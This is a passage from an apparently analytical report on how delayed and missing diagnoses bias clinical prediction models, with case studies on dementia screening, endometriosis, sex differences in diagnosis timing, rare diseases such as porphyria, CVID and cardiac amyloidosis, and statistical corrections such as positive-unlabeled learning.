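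The patients who attended were unrepresentative of those invited. Completion rates were 52% to 74% lower among older patients, Black and Asian patients and, at UCSF, Spanish speakers, than among younger or white patients, even though UCSF offered visits in Spanish, Mandarin and Cantonese. The adjusted threshold for Black patients increased the number invited, but it could not affect whether they attended. If a health system later retrained the model on diagnoses from such a programme, the new labels would miss more cases in the groups that were less likely to attend.

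The trial's main outcome is the number of new dementia diagnoses in the records over 12 months, compared with usual care. The UCSF part of the trial finished in January 2026, according to the registration reproduced by Syfrah (2023), but the team does not appear to have published this result yet.

### Whether an earlier diagnosis helps

Efforts to find undiagnosed dementia assume that people are better off knowing they have it, and the Task Force found insufficient evidence for that too. Dublin and colleagues list anxiety, depression, stigma and loss of independence among the possible harms, and Coley and colleagues add a higher risk of suicide. Most people whom eRADAR flags do not have dementia and may worry needlessly. Private Medicare plans also have a financial reason to look for more cases, because the government pays them more for members with a dementia diagnosis, whether or not the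 diagnosis helps the patient.

Supporters of earlier diagnosis reply that doctors can treat some causes of memory loss, and that patients can make decisions about money and care while they still can. Patient advisers to the eRADAR trial asked for a threshold at which more people would be invited, because they valued finding out early. These are good reasons to offer an assessment to people who want one, but they do not show that a programme improves patients' lives. The Indianapolis trial measured only diagnoses and tests. The eRADAR trial also tracks emergency visits, hospital stays and patients' experiences, so it should provide better evidence of whether patients benefit.

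A diagnosis in the records may not change much by itself. In the study that Minhas describes, people whose records showed dementia but who did not report having it were less engaged in care and had done less planning. Some may have been too ill to do either, but others may never have understood that they had a diagnosis.

Newer drugs for Alzheimer's disease strengthen the case for early diagnosis and against training models on recorded diagnoses. Lecanemab and donanemab have slowed the disease in some patients, but regulators have approved them only for its early stages. Most recorded diagnoses come late, so a model trained on them will tend to flag people who resemble late-stage patients, many of whom can no longer benefit from the drugs.

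## Endometriosis: a label that arrives years after the symptoms

The dementia researchers in Washington State could examine every participant every two years, but diagnosing endometriosis has long involved an operation. In endometriosis, tissue similar to the lining of the uterus grows elsewhere, usually in the pelvis, where it can cause inflammation and scarring. An estimated 5% to 10% of women of reproductive age have it. Many have severe period pain, pain during sex, bowel trouble or difficulty getting pregnant, but some have no symptoms.

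Endometriosis causes symptoms similar to those of irritable bowel syndrome and other common conditions, so doctors have traditionally confirmed it by laparoscopy. A surgeon inserts a camera through a small cut in the abdomen, looks for growths and usually sends a sample to a laboratory. Ultrasound and MRI can now show many larger growths but may miss small ones. Since 2022, the main European guideline has recommended laparoscopy only when scans find nothing or when treatment without a confirmed diagnosis has failed or is unsuitable, according to *Explainable machine learning models for endometriosis diagnosis* (Chen and Chen, 2026). A recorded diagnosis may therefore rest on an operation, a scan or a doctor's judgement.

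### Where the years go

De Corte, Klinghardt and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Diagnose Endometriosis*, reviewed 17 studies published since 2018. Average waits from first symptoms to diagnosis ranged from 5 to 12 years. Four of the surveys also asked women when they first saw a doctor about their symptoms, which divides the wait in two:

| Survey | Years before first visit | Years from first visit to diagnosis | Total |
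|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 2.9 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| Australia | 2.9 | 4.9 | 8 |
| Canada | 3.1 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| France (medians) | 4 | 8 | 12 |

De Corte and colleagues conclude that doctors account for most of the delay. That is true in three of these surveys but not in the Canadian one, which found its 1,686 diagnosed women by questioning 30,000 women. Online surveys may attract women with unusually bad experiences, so the doctors' share could be smaller than it looks.

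Studies of medical records find much shorter waits, with means of 2.1 to 3.7 years. They count from the first symptom in the record, so they miss the years before a woman mentions the symptom to a doctor. They may also cut off the longest waits. In the largest study, which used American insurance claims for 11,793 women, nobody waited more than five years, which suggests that the researchers looked back no further.

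Li, Feng and Ye (2025), in *Factors contributing to the delayed diagnosis of endometriosis*, sort the causes of delay into three groups. Patients may think severe period pain is normal, often because their families do, or feel too embarrassed to mention it. Doctors may blame the symptoms on irritable bowel syndrome or stress, or suppress them with hormones without looking for a cause. Health services add to the delay through waiting lists, and in some countries patients can see a specialist only if a general practitioner refers them.

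The review also tries to measure how much each group contributes. It gives almost identical effect sizes for patients (1.94) and doctors (2.00), and none for health services because there were too few data. These numbers deserve little weight because only ten studies qualified, and four of them used interviews or focus groups, which do not normally produce the averages the calculation needs.

A British study of 101 women, included in both reviews, gives a better idea of where the delay occurs. The median wait was 8 years in total, but only 1 year between GP and gynaecologist, and less than a year between gynaecologist and diagnosis. Most of the delay therefore came before referral. Women who felt that their GP had not taken their pain seriously waited a median of 12 years from their first symptoms, compared with 6 for the others. However, the women gave these accounts after diagnosis, and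 a long wait may have affected how they remembered their GP.

It is hard to tell whether the delay is getting shorter. In the New Zealand survey, the wait between first seeing a doctor and being diagnosed fell from 8.4 years before 2005 to 2.0 years after 2012. If those periods refer to the year of the first visit, censoring explains at least part of the fall. The survey took place in 2021, so a woman who first saw a doctor in 2015 could report a wait of six years at most, and women who were still undiagnosed had no delay to report. A later survey there, *A decade to wait*, found a mean total delay of 9.6 years, and *Epidemiology, Risk Factors, Diagnosis, and Comorbidities of Endometriosis* concludes that the delay has not meaningfully fallen in 20 years. Scans have not obviously shortened it. In the later New Zealand survey, women diagnosed by scan had waited about as long as those diagnosed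 by surgery (10.4 and 9.5 years), although only 69 women were diagnosed by scan.

### Who becomes a positive example

Before a woman with endometriosis can become a positive example in a surgical dataset, several things have to happen:

1. She decides that her pain is not normal and sees a doctor.
2. The doctor believes her and suspects a gynaecological cause.
3. The doctor refers her to a gynaecologist.
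4. The gynaecologist offers surgery and she accepts.
5. The surgeon finds the tissue and the laboratory confirms it.

The recording propensity is the product of the probabilities of these five steps, each calculated for women who completed the one before. Suppose the disease is equally common in two groups of women, but women in the first have an 80% chance of completing each step and women in the second have a 60% chance. About 33% of the first group's cases would reach the dataset, compared with 8% of the second group's. A moderate difference at each step would make the disease look about a quarter as common in the second group.

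Some characteristics do seem to matter. In one small study in the review by De Corte and colleagues, obese patients waited a median of 18.4 months for a surgical diagnosis, compared with 3.8 months for patients of normal or low weight. Taking labels from scans or diagnosis codes can remove the need for surgery, but a woman still has to see a doctor who believes her. (Some models for rare diseases, discussed later, treat referral as a separate step.)

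Women who drop out before diagnosis stay in general medical records, where they count as healthy, but are missing from surgical datasets. The comparison group in a surgical dataset consists of women who had an operation or hospital treatment but turned out not to have endometriosis. A model trained on surgical data therefore learns to tell endometriosis from other gynaecological problems in hospital patients. Its training data doesn't include patients such as a 17-year-old whose GP has told her that period pain is normal.

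### Models with three kinds of label

Developers have taken endometriosis labels from surgery, medical records and women's own reports. *Emerging Pathways to Non-Invasive Diagnosis in Endometriosis* (Markov, Gurung and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with surgical labels by Nnoaham and colleagues, which used a 25-item questionnaire that women completed before their first laparoscopy. In *Machine learning algorithms as new screening approach for patients with endometriosis*, Bendifallah, Puchar and colleagues (2022) trained their models on users of a French health platform and tested them on women who had all had a laparoscopy. Chen and Chen used patients from one Chinese hospital, and also describe a model by Tore and colleagues based on a large set of patient records. Goldstein and Cohen (2023) recruited women through Facebook for *Self-report symptom-based endometriosis prediction using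 machine learning*.

| Model | Source of label | People in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nnoaham and colleagues | Surgery | Women having a first laparoscopy | 0.68 (0.85 for advanced disease) |
| Bendifallah and colleagues | Surgery | 87 with endometriosis, 13 without | 0.93 |
| Chen and Chen | Surgery | 36 with endometriosis, 34 without | 0.88 |
| Tore and colleagues | Patient records | 627,566 records, 0.82% with endometriosis | 0.73 |
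| Goldstein and Cohen | Self-report | 474 diagnosed, 412 undiagnosed | 0.94 |

None of these tests separately assessed women whose symptoms had recently begun, the people an early-warning tool is meant to help. The AUROCs also depend heavily on the comparison group. The lowest comes from the study by Nnoaham and colleagues, where both groups had problems serious enough to justify surgery. This comparison is hard but probably fair. In that study, the model was much better at recognising advanced disease than endometriosis in general.

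The 0.93 that Bendifallah and colleagues report is less reliable than it looks. Only 13 women in the test did not have endometriosis. The best model correctly cleared 12 of them (92%), but with so few women, the true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to nearly 100%. Of the 87 women with the disease, 79 had growths deep in the tissue and only 3 had purely superficial disease. One of the model's 16 inputs was a history of surgery for endometriosis, a clear case of label leakage because a woman who has had that surgery has already been diagnosed.

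The comparison group in Chen and Chen's study makes the model's task easier. In the training data, 33% of women without endometriosis had been through menopause, compared with 5% of those with it. Menopause became one of the model's six inputs, but it cannot help the model tell which 20-year-olds have endometriosis. The hospital's records also seem to miss symptoms. They list pain during bowel movements for none of the 233 patients, whereas 51% of the diagnosed women in the Facebook survey reported it. Chen and Chen accept that their model is biased towards women who need surgery.

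The patient records that Tore and colleagues used should cover a wider range of people, but only 0.82% had an endometriosis diagnosis, far below the usual prevalence estimate of 5% to 10%. Some of that gap may come from including patients outside the reproductive years. The model's positive predictive value was 1.5%, meaning that only 1.5% of the patients it flagged had a recorded diagnosis and the rest count as false alarms. If 5% of the patients actually had endometriosis, and the model flagged the undiagnosed cases as readily as the diagnosed ones, the true value would be about 9%, but nobody can tell from the records which figure is closer.

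### Asking women directly

Self-reports avoid the gaps in hospital records. Goldstein and Cohen used them to develop a tool for women who had not yet had any tests, asking about 56 symptoms in the past month. Their best model used 24 of the symptoms and had a sensitivity of 93%. But its positive examples were members of Facebook endometriosis groups who had already been tested and diagnosed. One of the 24 symptoms was ovarian cysts, which women usually learn about from a scan. Among the diagnosed women, 43% reported cysts, compared with 1% of the others.

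Period pain was also remarkably rare among the undiagnosed women, at 5% compared with 76% of the diagnosed women. Asking only about period pain, with no machine learning, would give an AUROC of about 0.86. A woman deciding whether to see a doctor about painful periods needs to know how her pain differs from that of other women with painful periods, but this sample contained only about 20 undiagnosed women with period pain.

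Some of those women may have had endometriosis. Goldstein and Cohen acknowledge this but expect little bias because the disease affects only 5% to 10% of women. If half of all cases are undiagnosed, the comparison group of 412 women would still include roughly 10 to 20 hidden cases. These could be a large share of the women in the group with period pain, whom the model was trained to classify as healthy.

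Balogh, Hudelist and colleagues (2024), in *FEMaLe*, describe a much larger project with a similar design. It plans to recruit 5,000 women with confirmed endometriosis and 5,000 "without diagnosed endometriosis" through a mobile app in eight European countries. Participants are aged 18 to 45 and answer questions every month for a year. The published protocol contains no accuracy results. Repeated answers could show how symptoms develop, and the team plans to link them to registered diagnoses, which might reveal some cases in the comparison group. But Balogh and colleagues put the average diagnostic delay in Hungary at 3.9 years. If waits follow the exponential pattern used earlier, only about 23% of the hidden cases would be diagnosed during the one-year study.

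None of these projects tested women for endometriosis regardless of symptoms, as UK Biobank did with blood tests for diabetes. Operating on thousands of healthy women for research would be hard to justify. The harm that late labels do to endometriosis models is therefore an inference from how researchers chose their samples, and none of these studies measured it. A reliable test that doesn't require surgery could let researchers measure it. Markov and colleagues describe a saliva test that detected 97% of cases with no false positives, but it still needs independent validation. Until then, a study could offer expert scans to a random sample of young women with period pain, although the scans would miss some smaller growths.

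### Diagnosed later or recognised later?

People often cite endometriosis as an example of doctors taking longer to recognise disease in women. Large studies do find that women are usually older at diagnosis. *Population-wide analysis of differences in disease progression patterns in men and women* (Westergaard, Moseley and colleagues, 2019) analysed 21 years of hospital records for 6.9 million people in Denmark. The average age at first diagnosis differed between the sexes for nearly 1,000 of the 1,369 diagnoses studied, and for most of these, women were older. Care in Denmark is free, so cost is unlikely to be the reason.

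But a later diagnosis does not have to mean slower recognition. Some diseases may begin later in women, and Westergaard and colleagues mention evidence that oestrogen protects against heart disease. Their data also left out visits to GPs, so a woman whose GP had treated her for years would seem newly ill when she first went to hospital. Women also live longer, which by itself raises their average age at diagnosis. Westergaard and colleagues warn against confusing age at diagnosis with age at onset. Columbia University's *Population-wide Characterization*, a website comparing American records, does this by calling the age at first recorded diagnosis "first age-of-onset".

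American data can show the opposite pattern. In *Unsupervised characterization of 100,272 EHR patients identifies high-risk groups and comorbidities*, women had earlier recorded diagnosis dates than men in almost every category of disease. They also had more visits (about 100 on average, compared with 86 for men) and were younger at their first visit. The date of a diagnosis evidently depends partly on how often a person sees a doctor.

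Measuring time to diagnosis from the first symptom is a better test than measuring it from birth. Sun, Hardin and colleagues (2023) did this with four large datasets in *Large-scale characterization of gender differences in diagnosis prevalence and time to diagnosis*. For most of 112 diseases, women had a longer gap between symptoms and diagnosis, even when the researchers counted only symptoms that both sexes have. Later onset cannot easily explain the longer gap, but more frequent visits might, because someone who often sees a doctor is likely to have a mild or unrelated symptom recorded sooner, which lengthens the measured gap.

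Registries that record when symptoms began, not just when a doctor first noted them, may avoid some of this problem. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases* found that women in a Spanish registry had 25% higher odds of a delayed diagnosis (95% confidence interval 7% to 45%). *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* also found later diagnoses in Italian women. The severity of a disease at diagnosis can be another sign of delay. *Sex-Based Disparities in Clinical Burden and Diagnostic Delay in COPD* found that women with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which narrows the airways, had longer delays and worse airflow at diagnosis than men. Later onset alone would not explain the worse airflow, although faster progression in women could.

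Given this evidence, doctors probably recognize at least some diseases more slowly in women, but this may be because women's symptoms are less typical. The reason matters because, as in the earlier two-group example, a model can learn from quickly diagnosed men to flag women early only if both groups have similar symptoms.

*Exploring Gender Disparities in Time to Diagnosis* (2020) provides a partial test, based on 195,000 patients and 29 conditions. Women again waited longer for a diagnosis, but classifiers trained without the patient's sex produced results that favoured men, according to a 2021 presentation of the work. The longer wait did not give the models an advantage in predicting women's diseases, although it should have given them more warning. Perhaps women's early symptoms are less specific, or doctors record them differently. The labels were still recorded diagnoses, so the test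 provides no information about people who were never diagnosed.

Doctors seem to recognise some diseases later in men than in women. *Frequency and prognostic outcomes of emergency diagnosis in 13 non-neoplastic conditions* examined how often English patients were diagnosed only through an emergency. The rate differed between the sexes for 12 of the 16 conditions that affect both, and it was higher in women for 8 of those 12. But the largest gaps were for brain tumours and tuberculosis, where emergency diagnosis was more common in men. Osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, is another example. In the Danish records, women tended to be diagnosed with osteoporosis before they were diagnosed with osteoporosis with a fracture, while men showed no consistent order. Westergaard and colleagues suggest that doctors often do not diagnose the disease in men until a bone breaks. A model trained on those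 records would have few examples of what osteoporosis looks like in a man before his first fracture.

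## Rare diseases: models trained on late diagnoses that flag patients earlier

People with rare diseases can wait even longer for a diagnosis than women with endometriosis. For acute hepatic porphyria, an inherited disorder that causes attacks of severe pain, the average wait is about 15 years. Several models trained on such late diagnoses have still flagged patients before their doctors diagnosed them, at least when researchers applied the models to old records. This suggests that a model can do more than reproduce the delay in its labels. For one disease, tests have since confirmed the diagnosis in people whom a model flagged.

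### Back-dating a diagnosis

A late diagnosis has a misleading date but usually identifies the right patient. If a doctor confirms in 2020 that a woman has porphyria, her unexplained stomach pains in 2014 were probably an early sign of it. A one-year label would make her 2014 record an example of a healthy patient. A developer can instead count her as a case from the start, and use the date only to decide which parts of her record to remove:

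1. Confirm the diagnosis from test results or the full record, because codes are often wrong.
2. Delete everything from the day a clinician first suspected the disease.
3. Train a model to distinguish what is left from the records of other patients.
4. Apply the model to each patient's record as it stood at earlier dates, and note when the score first crosses the threshold.

A model trained on late diagnoses can flag patients earlier only if their early records contain signs of the disease. *Reimagining care of people living with rare diseases with artificial intelligence* describes a search of doctors' notes for weak muscle tone, delayed development and other early signs of a rare inherited disorder. The search could have flagged confirmed or likely cases years earlier from notes that already existed.

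The disease must also have been present at the earlier date. That is a fairly safe assumption for an inherited disorder that has already caused symptoms, but for a disease that begins in old age, going back ten years would label healthy people as ill. In *Leveraging Ensemble Machine Learning Models for the Detection of Primary Myelofibrosis*, a study of a rare blood cancer at ten Polish hospitals, Sycz, Dabrowski and colleagues (2026) went back only two years. Even in those two years, patients saw doctors more often as diagnosis approached, so the researchers left the number of visits out of the inputs. They kept a code for "observation for suspected disease", which looks like label leakage, though they argue it was too uncommon to matter much.

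The models also flagged some people whose labels were wrong. Physicians reviewed 150 people whom the models had flagged but who had no code for myelofibrosis. Five had a confirmed case, and another six were waiting for a biopsy. Biopsies had ruled out the disease in 41, and 72 had never had the relevant tests.

### Two models for porphyria

In acute hepatic porphyria, the body makes haem (the iron-containing part of haemoglobin) incorrectly, and the chemicals that build up damage the nerves. About 1 person in 100,000 has symptoms. A fairly cheap urine test can detect the disease, but the symptoms resemble those of common conditions and few doctors think to order it.

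Bhasuran, Schmolly and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing diagnostic delays in Acute Hepatic Porphyria using electronic health records data*, used records from two University of California hospital systems, in San Francisco (UCSF) and Los Angeles (UCLA). They had only 72 confirmed cases. Before becoming a confirmed case, a patient needs a doctor to suspect porphyria and then a positive test, and different things may predict each step. The researchers therefore trained separate models:

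- The *referral* model compared 747 patients whom doctors had referred for porphyria testing with 99,849 patients who had seen a doctor about abdominal pain but had no referral.
- The *diagnosis* model compared the 72 patients with confirmed porphyria with 347 who had tested negative.

A single model that compared the 72 cases with everyone else would have mixed up the signs of porphyria with the things that make a doctor think of it. The diagnosis model avoids much of this problem because everyone in its training data had been tested, so few of its negative examples should be hidden cases. But it learns only from people whom doctors chose to test. The researchers flagged patients whose predicted chance was at least 10% for referral and at least 50% for a positive test. The low referral threshold let in many patients whom doctors would probably never refer, but excluded those too unlike the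 tested patients for the diagnosis model's predictions to be reliable.

Bhasuran and colleagues removed everything from the day of referral onwards, including that day's notes, which might have mentioned a doctor's plan to test. They then applied both models to the records of the UCSF cases as they stood at the end of each year from 2012 to 2022. The models would have flagged 71% of the patients before their year of diagnosis. The average gain was 1.2 years across all patients, which works out at about 1.7 years for those flagged early.

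That is a small part of a 15-year delay, although most patients' records did not go back far enough to show a much larger gain. The estimate may also be too optimistic, because the researchers had retrained the final models on all the cases, including these patients, before running this check. A fairer check would have tested each patient with a model trained without that patient's records.

### Seventeen negative tests

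Bhasuran and colleagues also looked for new cases. The models flagged 406 recent patients who had no diagnosis. The researchers expected to find 14 cases if a fifth of these people took a urine test. They reached 372, but only 10 completed the test, and all 10 tested negative.

Their explanation is that undiagnosed porphyria is very rare at these hospitals, and that the hospitals' rules limited how often they could contact patients about research. Both reasons are reasonable, but the forecast also looks too high. A forecast of 14 cases in a fifth of the patients implies about 70 among all 406, nearly as many as the two hospital systems had already confirmed. Both systems have porphyria specialists, so they had probably found many of their cases already.

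Ten negative tests are too few to show that the models failed. If 17% of the flagged patients had porphyria, as the forecast implies, ten tests would all be negative about 15% of the time. If each patient had a 50% chance, that would happen only about 0.1% of the time. The 50% figure is therefore almost certainly wrong for these patients, perhaps because the diagnosis model was trained on people whom doctors already had reason to test.

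An earlier attempt in Oregon had the same result. Hersh, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical study applying machine learning to detect a rare disease*, trained a model on 30 known cases and reviewed the 100 highest-scoring patients without a diagnosis. They found 22 with classic symptoms and no other explanation for them. Some of these patients had died, moved away, dropped out or could not be reached, and some doctors declined to take part. Seven patients took the test, and all were negative. The model's average precision was about 6%, which was 400 times better than choosing at random, but even at that rate seven tests would usually find nobody with the disease. Hersh and colleagues point out that the patients' doctors had agreed that the test was appropriate, so the model found people worth testing.

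### PheNet and the blinded chart review

Common variable immunodeficiency (CVID) affects about 1 person in 25,000, making it more common than porphyria. Patients make too few working antibodies and get repeated infections, often along with autoimmune disease. They may see a lung specialist for one problem and a sinus specialist for another, and typically wait 5 to 15 years before anyone connects the two problems.

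*Electronic health record signatures identify undiagnosed patients with common variable immunodeficiency disease* (Johnson, Stephens and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model called PheNet. The researchers began with about 3,200 UCLA patients who had a code for an antibody deficiency, but an immunologist who checked their records found that only 197 qualified as cases. Most of the others had the wrong code. PheNet's inputs were 44 types of diagnosis and the result of a blood test for IgG, the main antibody in blood.

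The look-back included 58 patients with at least a year of records before their first CVID code. Unlike in the porphyria study, each patient's score came from a model trained on other people. PheNet flagged 64% of the 58 patients before the code appeared, by a median of 244 days. That median does not support the claim in Johnson and colleagues' abstract that PheNet could have diagnosed more than half of their patients at least a year earlier, because at least half of the flagged patients gained less than a year.

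Some of the 244 days may also have come after a doctor already suspected an immune problem. Including the IgG test, which doctors mostly order when they have that suspicion, raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.95. In one patient Johnson and colleagues describe in detail, the score reached the top percentile only 41 days before the first immunodeficiency diagnosis. Removing everything after diagnosis from the test records also cut the AUROC by about 18%, so much of PheNet's apparent accuracy came from information that doctors would not yet have when they needed the warning.

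The researchers then applied PheNet to about 880,000 UCLA patients. They mixed the records of the 100 highest-scoring people without a CVID code with those of 100 people chosen at random, and gave them to an immunologist who did not know about the model. The immunologist rated each person from 1 (almost certainly not CVID) to 5 (definitely CVID):

| Rating | Highest PheNet scores | Random patients |
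|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 or 5 | 74% | 10% |
| 5 | 8% | 0% |

Johnson and colleagues call everyone with a rating of 3 or more "highly probable". That seems too generous, since 10% of the random patients would then be highly probable cases of a disease that affects 1 person in 25,000. The 8% is more convincing because it is about 2,000 times the rate in the general population, though a specialist hospital should have a higher rate anyway, and a rating of 5 could also go to someone diagnosed at another hospital. The review involved no new tests, so it shows that PheNet can find people who should see an immunologist, but not how many of them have CVID.

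### A prospective result in cardiac amyloidosis

The best confirmation so far comes from transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis, in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle. It can look like ordinary heart failure, and treatment works best early. *Prevalence of cardiac amyloidosis in screening studies*, a pooled analysis of 83 studies, found that about 13% of the heart failure patients had some form of cardiac amyloidosis. There are therefore far more undiagnosed cases for a model to find than with porphyria.

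*Artificial Intelligence for the Diagnosis of Transthyretin Amyloid Cardiomyopathy* (Jamileh, Elmewafy and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 studies of models for this disease. In one, a model that analyses quick bedside ultrasound videos would have flagged 23 of 48 patients a median of 1.9 years before their diagnosis. In another, Jain and colleagues deployed ATTRACTnet, a model that combines heart tracings, ultrasound measurements, demographics and orthopaedic diagnoses (transthyretin amyloid often damages tendons and nerves before the heart). ATTRACTnet flagged 1,471 people, of whom 256 were eligible for follow-up and 50 had a confirmatory test. Of those 50, 24 had the disease, and 21 of the 24 started treatment.

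The 48% success rate probably overstates the rate among all flagged patients, because those tested may have looked the most ill. But even if none of the other 206 eligible patients had amyloidosis, the rate would still be 9%. The programme also found cases 2.8 times as often as doctors had in an earlier period. It was not a randomised trial, and doctors' growing awareness of the disease could explain some of that increase.

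### An audit by race

Black Americans are more likely to have transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis. About 3.4% carry a gene variant that can cause it, according to *Transthyretin Cardiac Amyloidosis in a Safety-Net Hospital* (Rattan, Allison and colleagues, 2026). Yet they bear a disproportionate share of missed and delayed diagnoses of the disease, so a model trained on past diagnoses could be worse at finding it in Black patients.

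Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, checked this for existing models at Northwestern Medicine, a health system with 11 hospitals. They compared 176 patients with confirmed amyloidosis with 3,192 other heart failure patients of similar age and sex. In this sample, 20% of Black patients and 4% of white patients had confirmed amyloidosis. (The researchers fixed the overall rate at about 5%, so only the ratio between the groups is informative.)

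| Model | Main inputs | AUROC | Sensitivity, white / Black | Specificity, white / Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims model | Diagnosis codes | 0.49 | – | – |
| Mayo score | Age, sex, hypertension, ultrasound measurements | 0.79 | 64% / 68% | 86% / 86% |
| EchoNet-LVH | Ultrasound video | 0.88 | 56% / 54% | 99% / 96% |
| EchoGo Amyloidosis | Ultrasound video | 0.92 | 83% / 88% | 92% / 82% |

Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom a model leaves unflagged. The claims model did no better than chance, so the researchers left it out of the comparison by race. The ultrasound models did much better, probably because a video shows the heart itself, while a list of codes mostly shows what doctors have noticed.

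Hourmozdi and colleagues judged the risk of harm from racial bias to be low because the three remaining models did not miss a substantially larger share of cases in Black patients. They gave this measure priority because missed diagnosis is the harm that Black patients already suffer. By other measures the groups did differ. EchoGo flagged 18% of Black patients without recorded amyloidosis, compared with 8% of white ones. (Three of the study's authors work for Ultromics, the company that makes EchoGo.)

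The audit is good evidence that these models recognise amyloidosis in Black patients whom doctors have diagnosed, but much weaker evidence about those whom doctors have missed. Most of the comparison patients had never been tested for amyloidosis, so some of EchoGo's extra "false alarms" in Black patients may be real cases. The audit could also overstate EchoGo's sensitivity. Suppose 30 of the 243 Black comparison patients had undiagnosed amyloidosis, about the rate in the screening studies, and EchoGo flagged only 10 of them. Its true sensitivity in Black patients would be about 70% instead of 88%, and the audit could not have detected this. The figure for white patients could be wrong in the same way.

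Another problem is that the confirmed cases' ultrasounds were taken no more than six months before diagnosis, and some were taken after it. If Black patients are diagnosed at a later stage, their hearts will show clearer signs by then, so a model could be as sensitive for them as for other patients at diagnosis but still flag them later in the disease. Testing Black patients whether or not doctors suspect the disease would help settle this. *Clinical and social determinants of health features of SARS-CoV-2 infection* describes a study called SCAN-MP, which is using heart scans to measure how common the disease is among older Black and Caribbean Hispanic people with heart failure.

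### Patients whom nobody suspected

Labels can be back-dated only for patients who are eventually diagnosed. About half of people with rare diseases in the UK never are, according to research cited in *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* (Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Undiagnosed patients usually count as healthy in the training data, like the people in UK Biobank whose anaemia nobody recorded. Bhasuran and colleagues accept that their models cannot find patients who have almost no chance of a diagnosis. They suggest that some people go undiagnosed because they cannot afford enough visits, fear learning that they have a hereditary disease, or move between health systems. Doctors may also dismiss the complaints of young women, who have porphyria more often than men.

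Sycz and colleagues note that people with mild or unusual symptoms are the most likely to go undiagnosed. The early signs in undiagnosed patients may therefore also differ from those in diagnosed patients.

Experts can use medical knowledge to write rules that flag patients, instead of training a model on diagnosed patients. Boardman-Pretty and colleagues tested such rules for 34 rare diseases on British general practice records. The typical rule found only 3.8% of the diagnosed cases, because the records often lacked the relevant signs. Most flags for eosinophilic oesophagitis, which inflames the gullet, came before the diagnosis, but most flags for Turner syndrome, a chromosomal condition in girls and women, came after it.

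Spielvogel, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for patients at risk for cardiac amyloidosis via electronic health records*, measured how well a model finds unsuspected patients. Hospitals often scan bones for reasons unrelated to the heart, such as looking for cancer, but the scans can also reveal amyloidosis. The researchers collected scans of 13,137 patients from Vienna and Essen, taken for any reason, and trained a model called Amylo-Detect on part of the Vienna data to predict which scans would suggest the disease. Of the 388 patients whose scans suggested amyloidosis, 42 had been scanned for another reason and nobody had suspected they had it.

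Amylo-Detect flagged 12 of these 42, or 29%. The sensitivities that Spielvogel and colleagues report imply that it flagged about 75% of the patients whom doctors had suspected. The unsuspected patients were less likely to have carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve in the wrist. This was the model's most important input and is also a well-known warning sign for doctors. The 12 are still a gain, since doctors had overlooked all of them. But all 42 had gone to hospital for a scan, and the model might find an even smaller share of cases among people who see doctors less often.

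## Statistical corrections for late and missing diagnoses

The researchers in Vienna and Essen had scans taken for other reasons, so they could count the amyloidosis patients whom nobody had suspected. Most developers have only the records, and statisticians have proposed several ways to correct for the cases those records miss.

Diagnosis codes alone cannot show how many cases are missing. Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients have a code for a disease. If half of all cases get a code, 4% of the patients are ill, but if only a tenth do, 20% are. The same uncertainty applies to each type of patient, so if smokers have the code twice as often as non-smokers, they may be ill twice as often, or they may be ill just as often but see doctors more. Every correction therefore needs either an assumption about how doctors find and record the disease or another kind of data, such as the dates of negative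 tests.

### Positive-unlabeled learning

In positive-unlabeled learning, some cases have a label and everyone else is treated as unknown instead of healthy. The simplest version, which Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published in 2008, assumes that the recording propensity is the same number, c, for everyone with the disease. If x stands for a patient's inputs, then

P(ill | x) = P(recorded | x) / c

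A developer can train an ordinary model on recorded diagnoses and divide its output by c, the fraction of patients with the disease whose diagnosis is recorded. If c is 0.5, a patient with a 3% chance of a recorded diagnosis has a 6% chance of having the disease. Estimating c requires other information. A developer who knows the true rate of the disease can divide the recorded rate by it. Another option is to check what fraction of a group of patients known to have the disease have the diagnosis code.

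A constant c does not change the patients' ranking, so the correction helps a clinic that tests everyone above a 5% risk, for example, but not one that tests only the 100 highest-scoring patients.

The formula can change the order only if c varies with the inputs, which means replacing c with c(x). This brings back the original problem, because for each type of patient the codes can be used to estimate only the product of the probability of illness and the probability that the illness is recorded. Methods that let c vary must restrict how it varies, for instance by assuming that only certain inputs affect recording.

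Case finding needs one more step. Take the two patients from the start of the report, who each had a 20% chance of disease but whose chances of having it recorded were 80% and 40%. Dividing by c(x) correctly gives both of them 20%. But if neither has a diagnosis, they are no longer equal. Doctors would probably have found the disease in the first patient by now, so the missing code is reassuring. For the second patient it means less. Writing g(x) for the probability of a record, the chance that somebody without a record is ill is

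P(ill | no record, x) = g(x) × (1 − c(x)) / [c(x) × (1 − g(x))]

With the full correction, the estimated risk is 4.8% for the first patient and 13% for the second, which is nearly three times as high. The uncorrected model had estimated the first patient's risk at twice the second's.

### Checking the correction against blood tests

Jeong and colleagues could test the assumption of a constant c because UK Biobank had analysed everyone's blood. If c were constant, nothing about a person with a disease-range value would help predict whether they already had a record of the disease, so the AUROC would be 0.5. The AUROCs given earlier were higher, from 0.67 for anaemia to 0.88 for diabetes, so c was not constant. Among people with diabetes-range values, 99% of those whose doctor had tested their HbA1c in the previous year had a record of diabetes, compared with 39% of the others. Some of those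 tests, however, were check-ups that followed a diagnosis.

The researchers then estimated a c(x) that varied between people and used it to correct models trained on recorded diagnoses. They left out the 512 columns of code history, so the results differ slightly from those given earlier. The table shows the number of cases found per 1,000 tests among the highest-scoring 10% of people without a record, first for logistic regression and then for gradient boosting.

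| Model | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on recorded diagnoses | 15.6 / 15.7 | 14.3 / 14.3 | 56.8 / 67.1 |
| The same, divided by c(x) | 16.0 / 16.0 | 14.8 / 14.7 | 59.2 / 70.3 |
| The same, with the full correction | 18.2 / 16.1 | 16.9 / 16.6 | 74.1 / 80.7 |
| Trained on blood tests | 20.5 / 19.4 | 17.2 / 17.4 | 73.3 / 89.7 |

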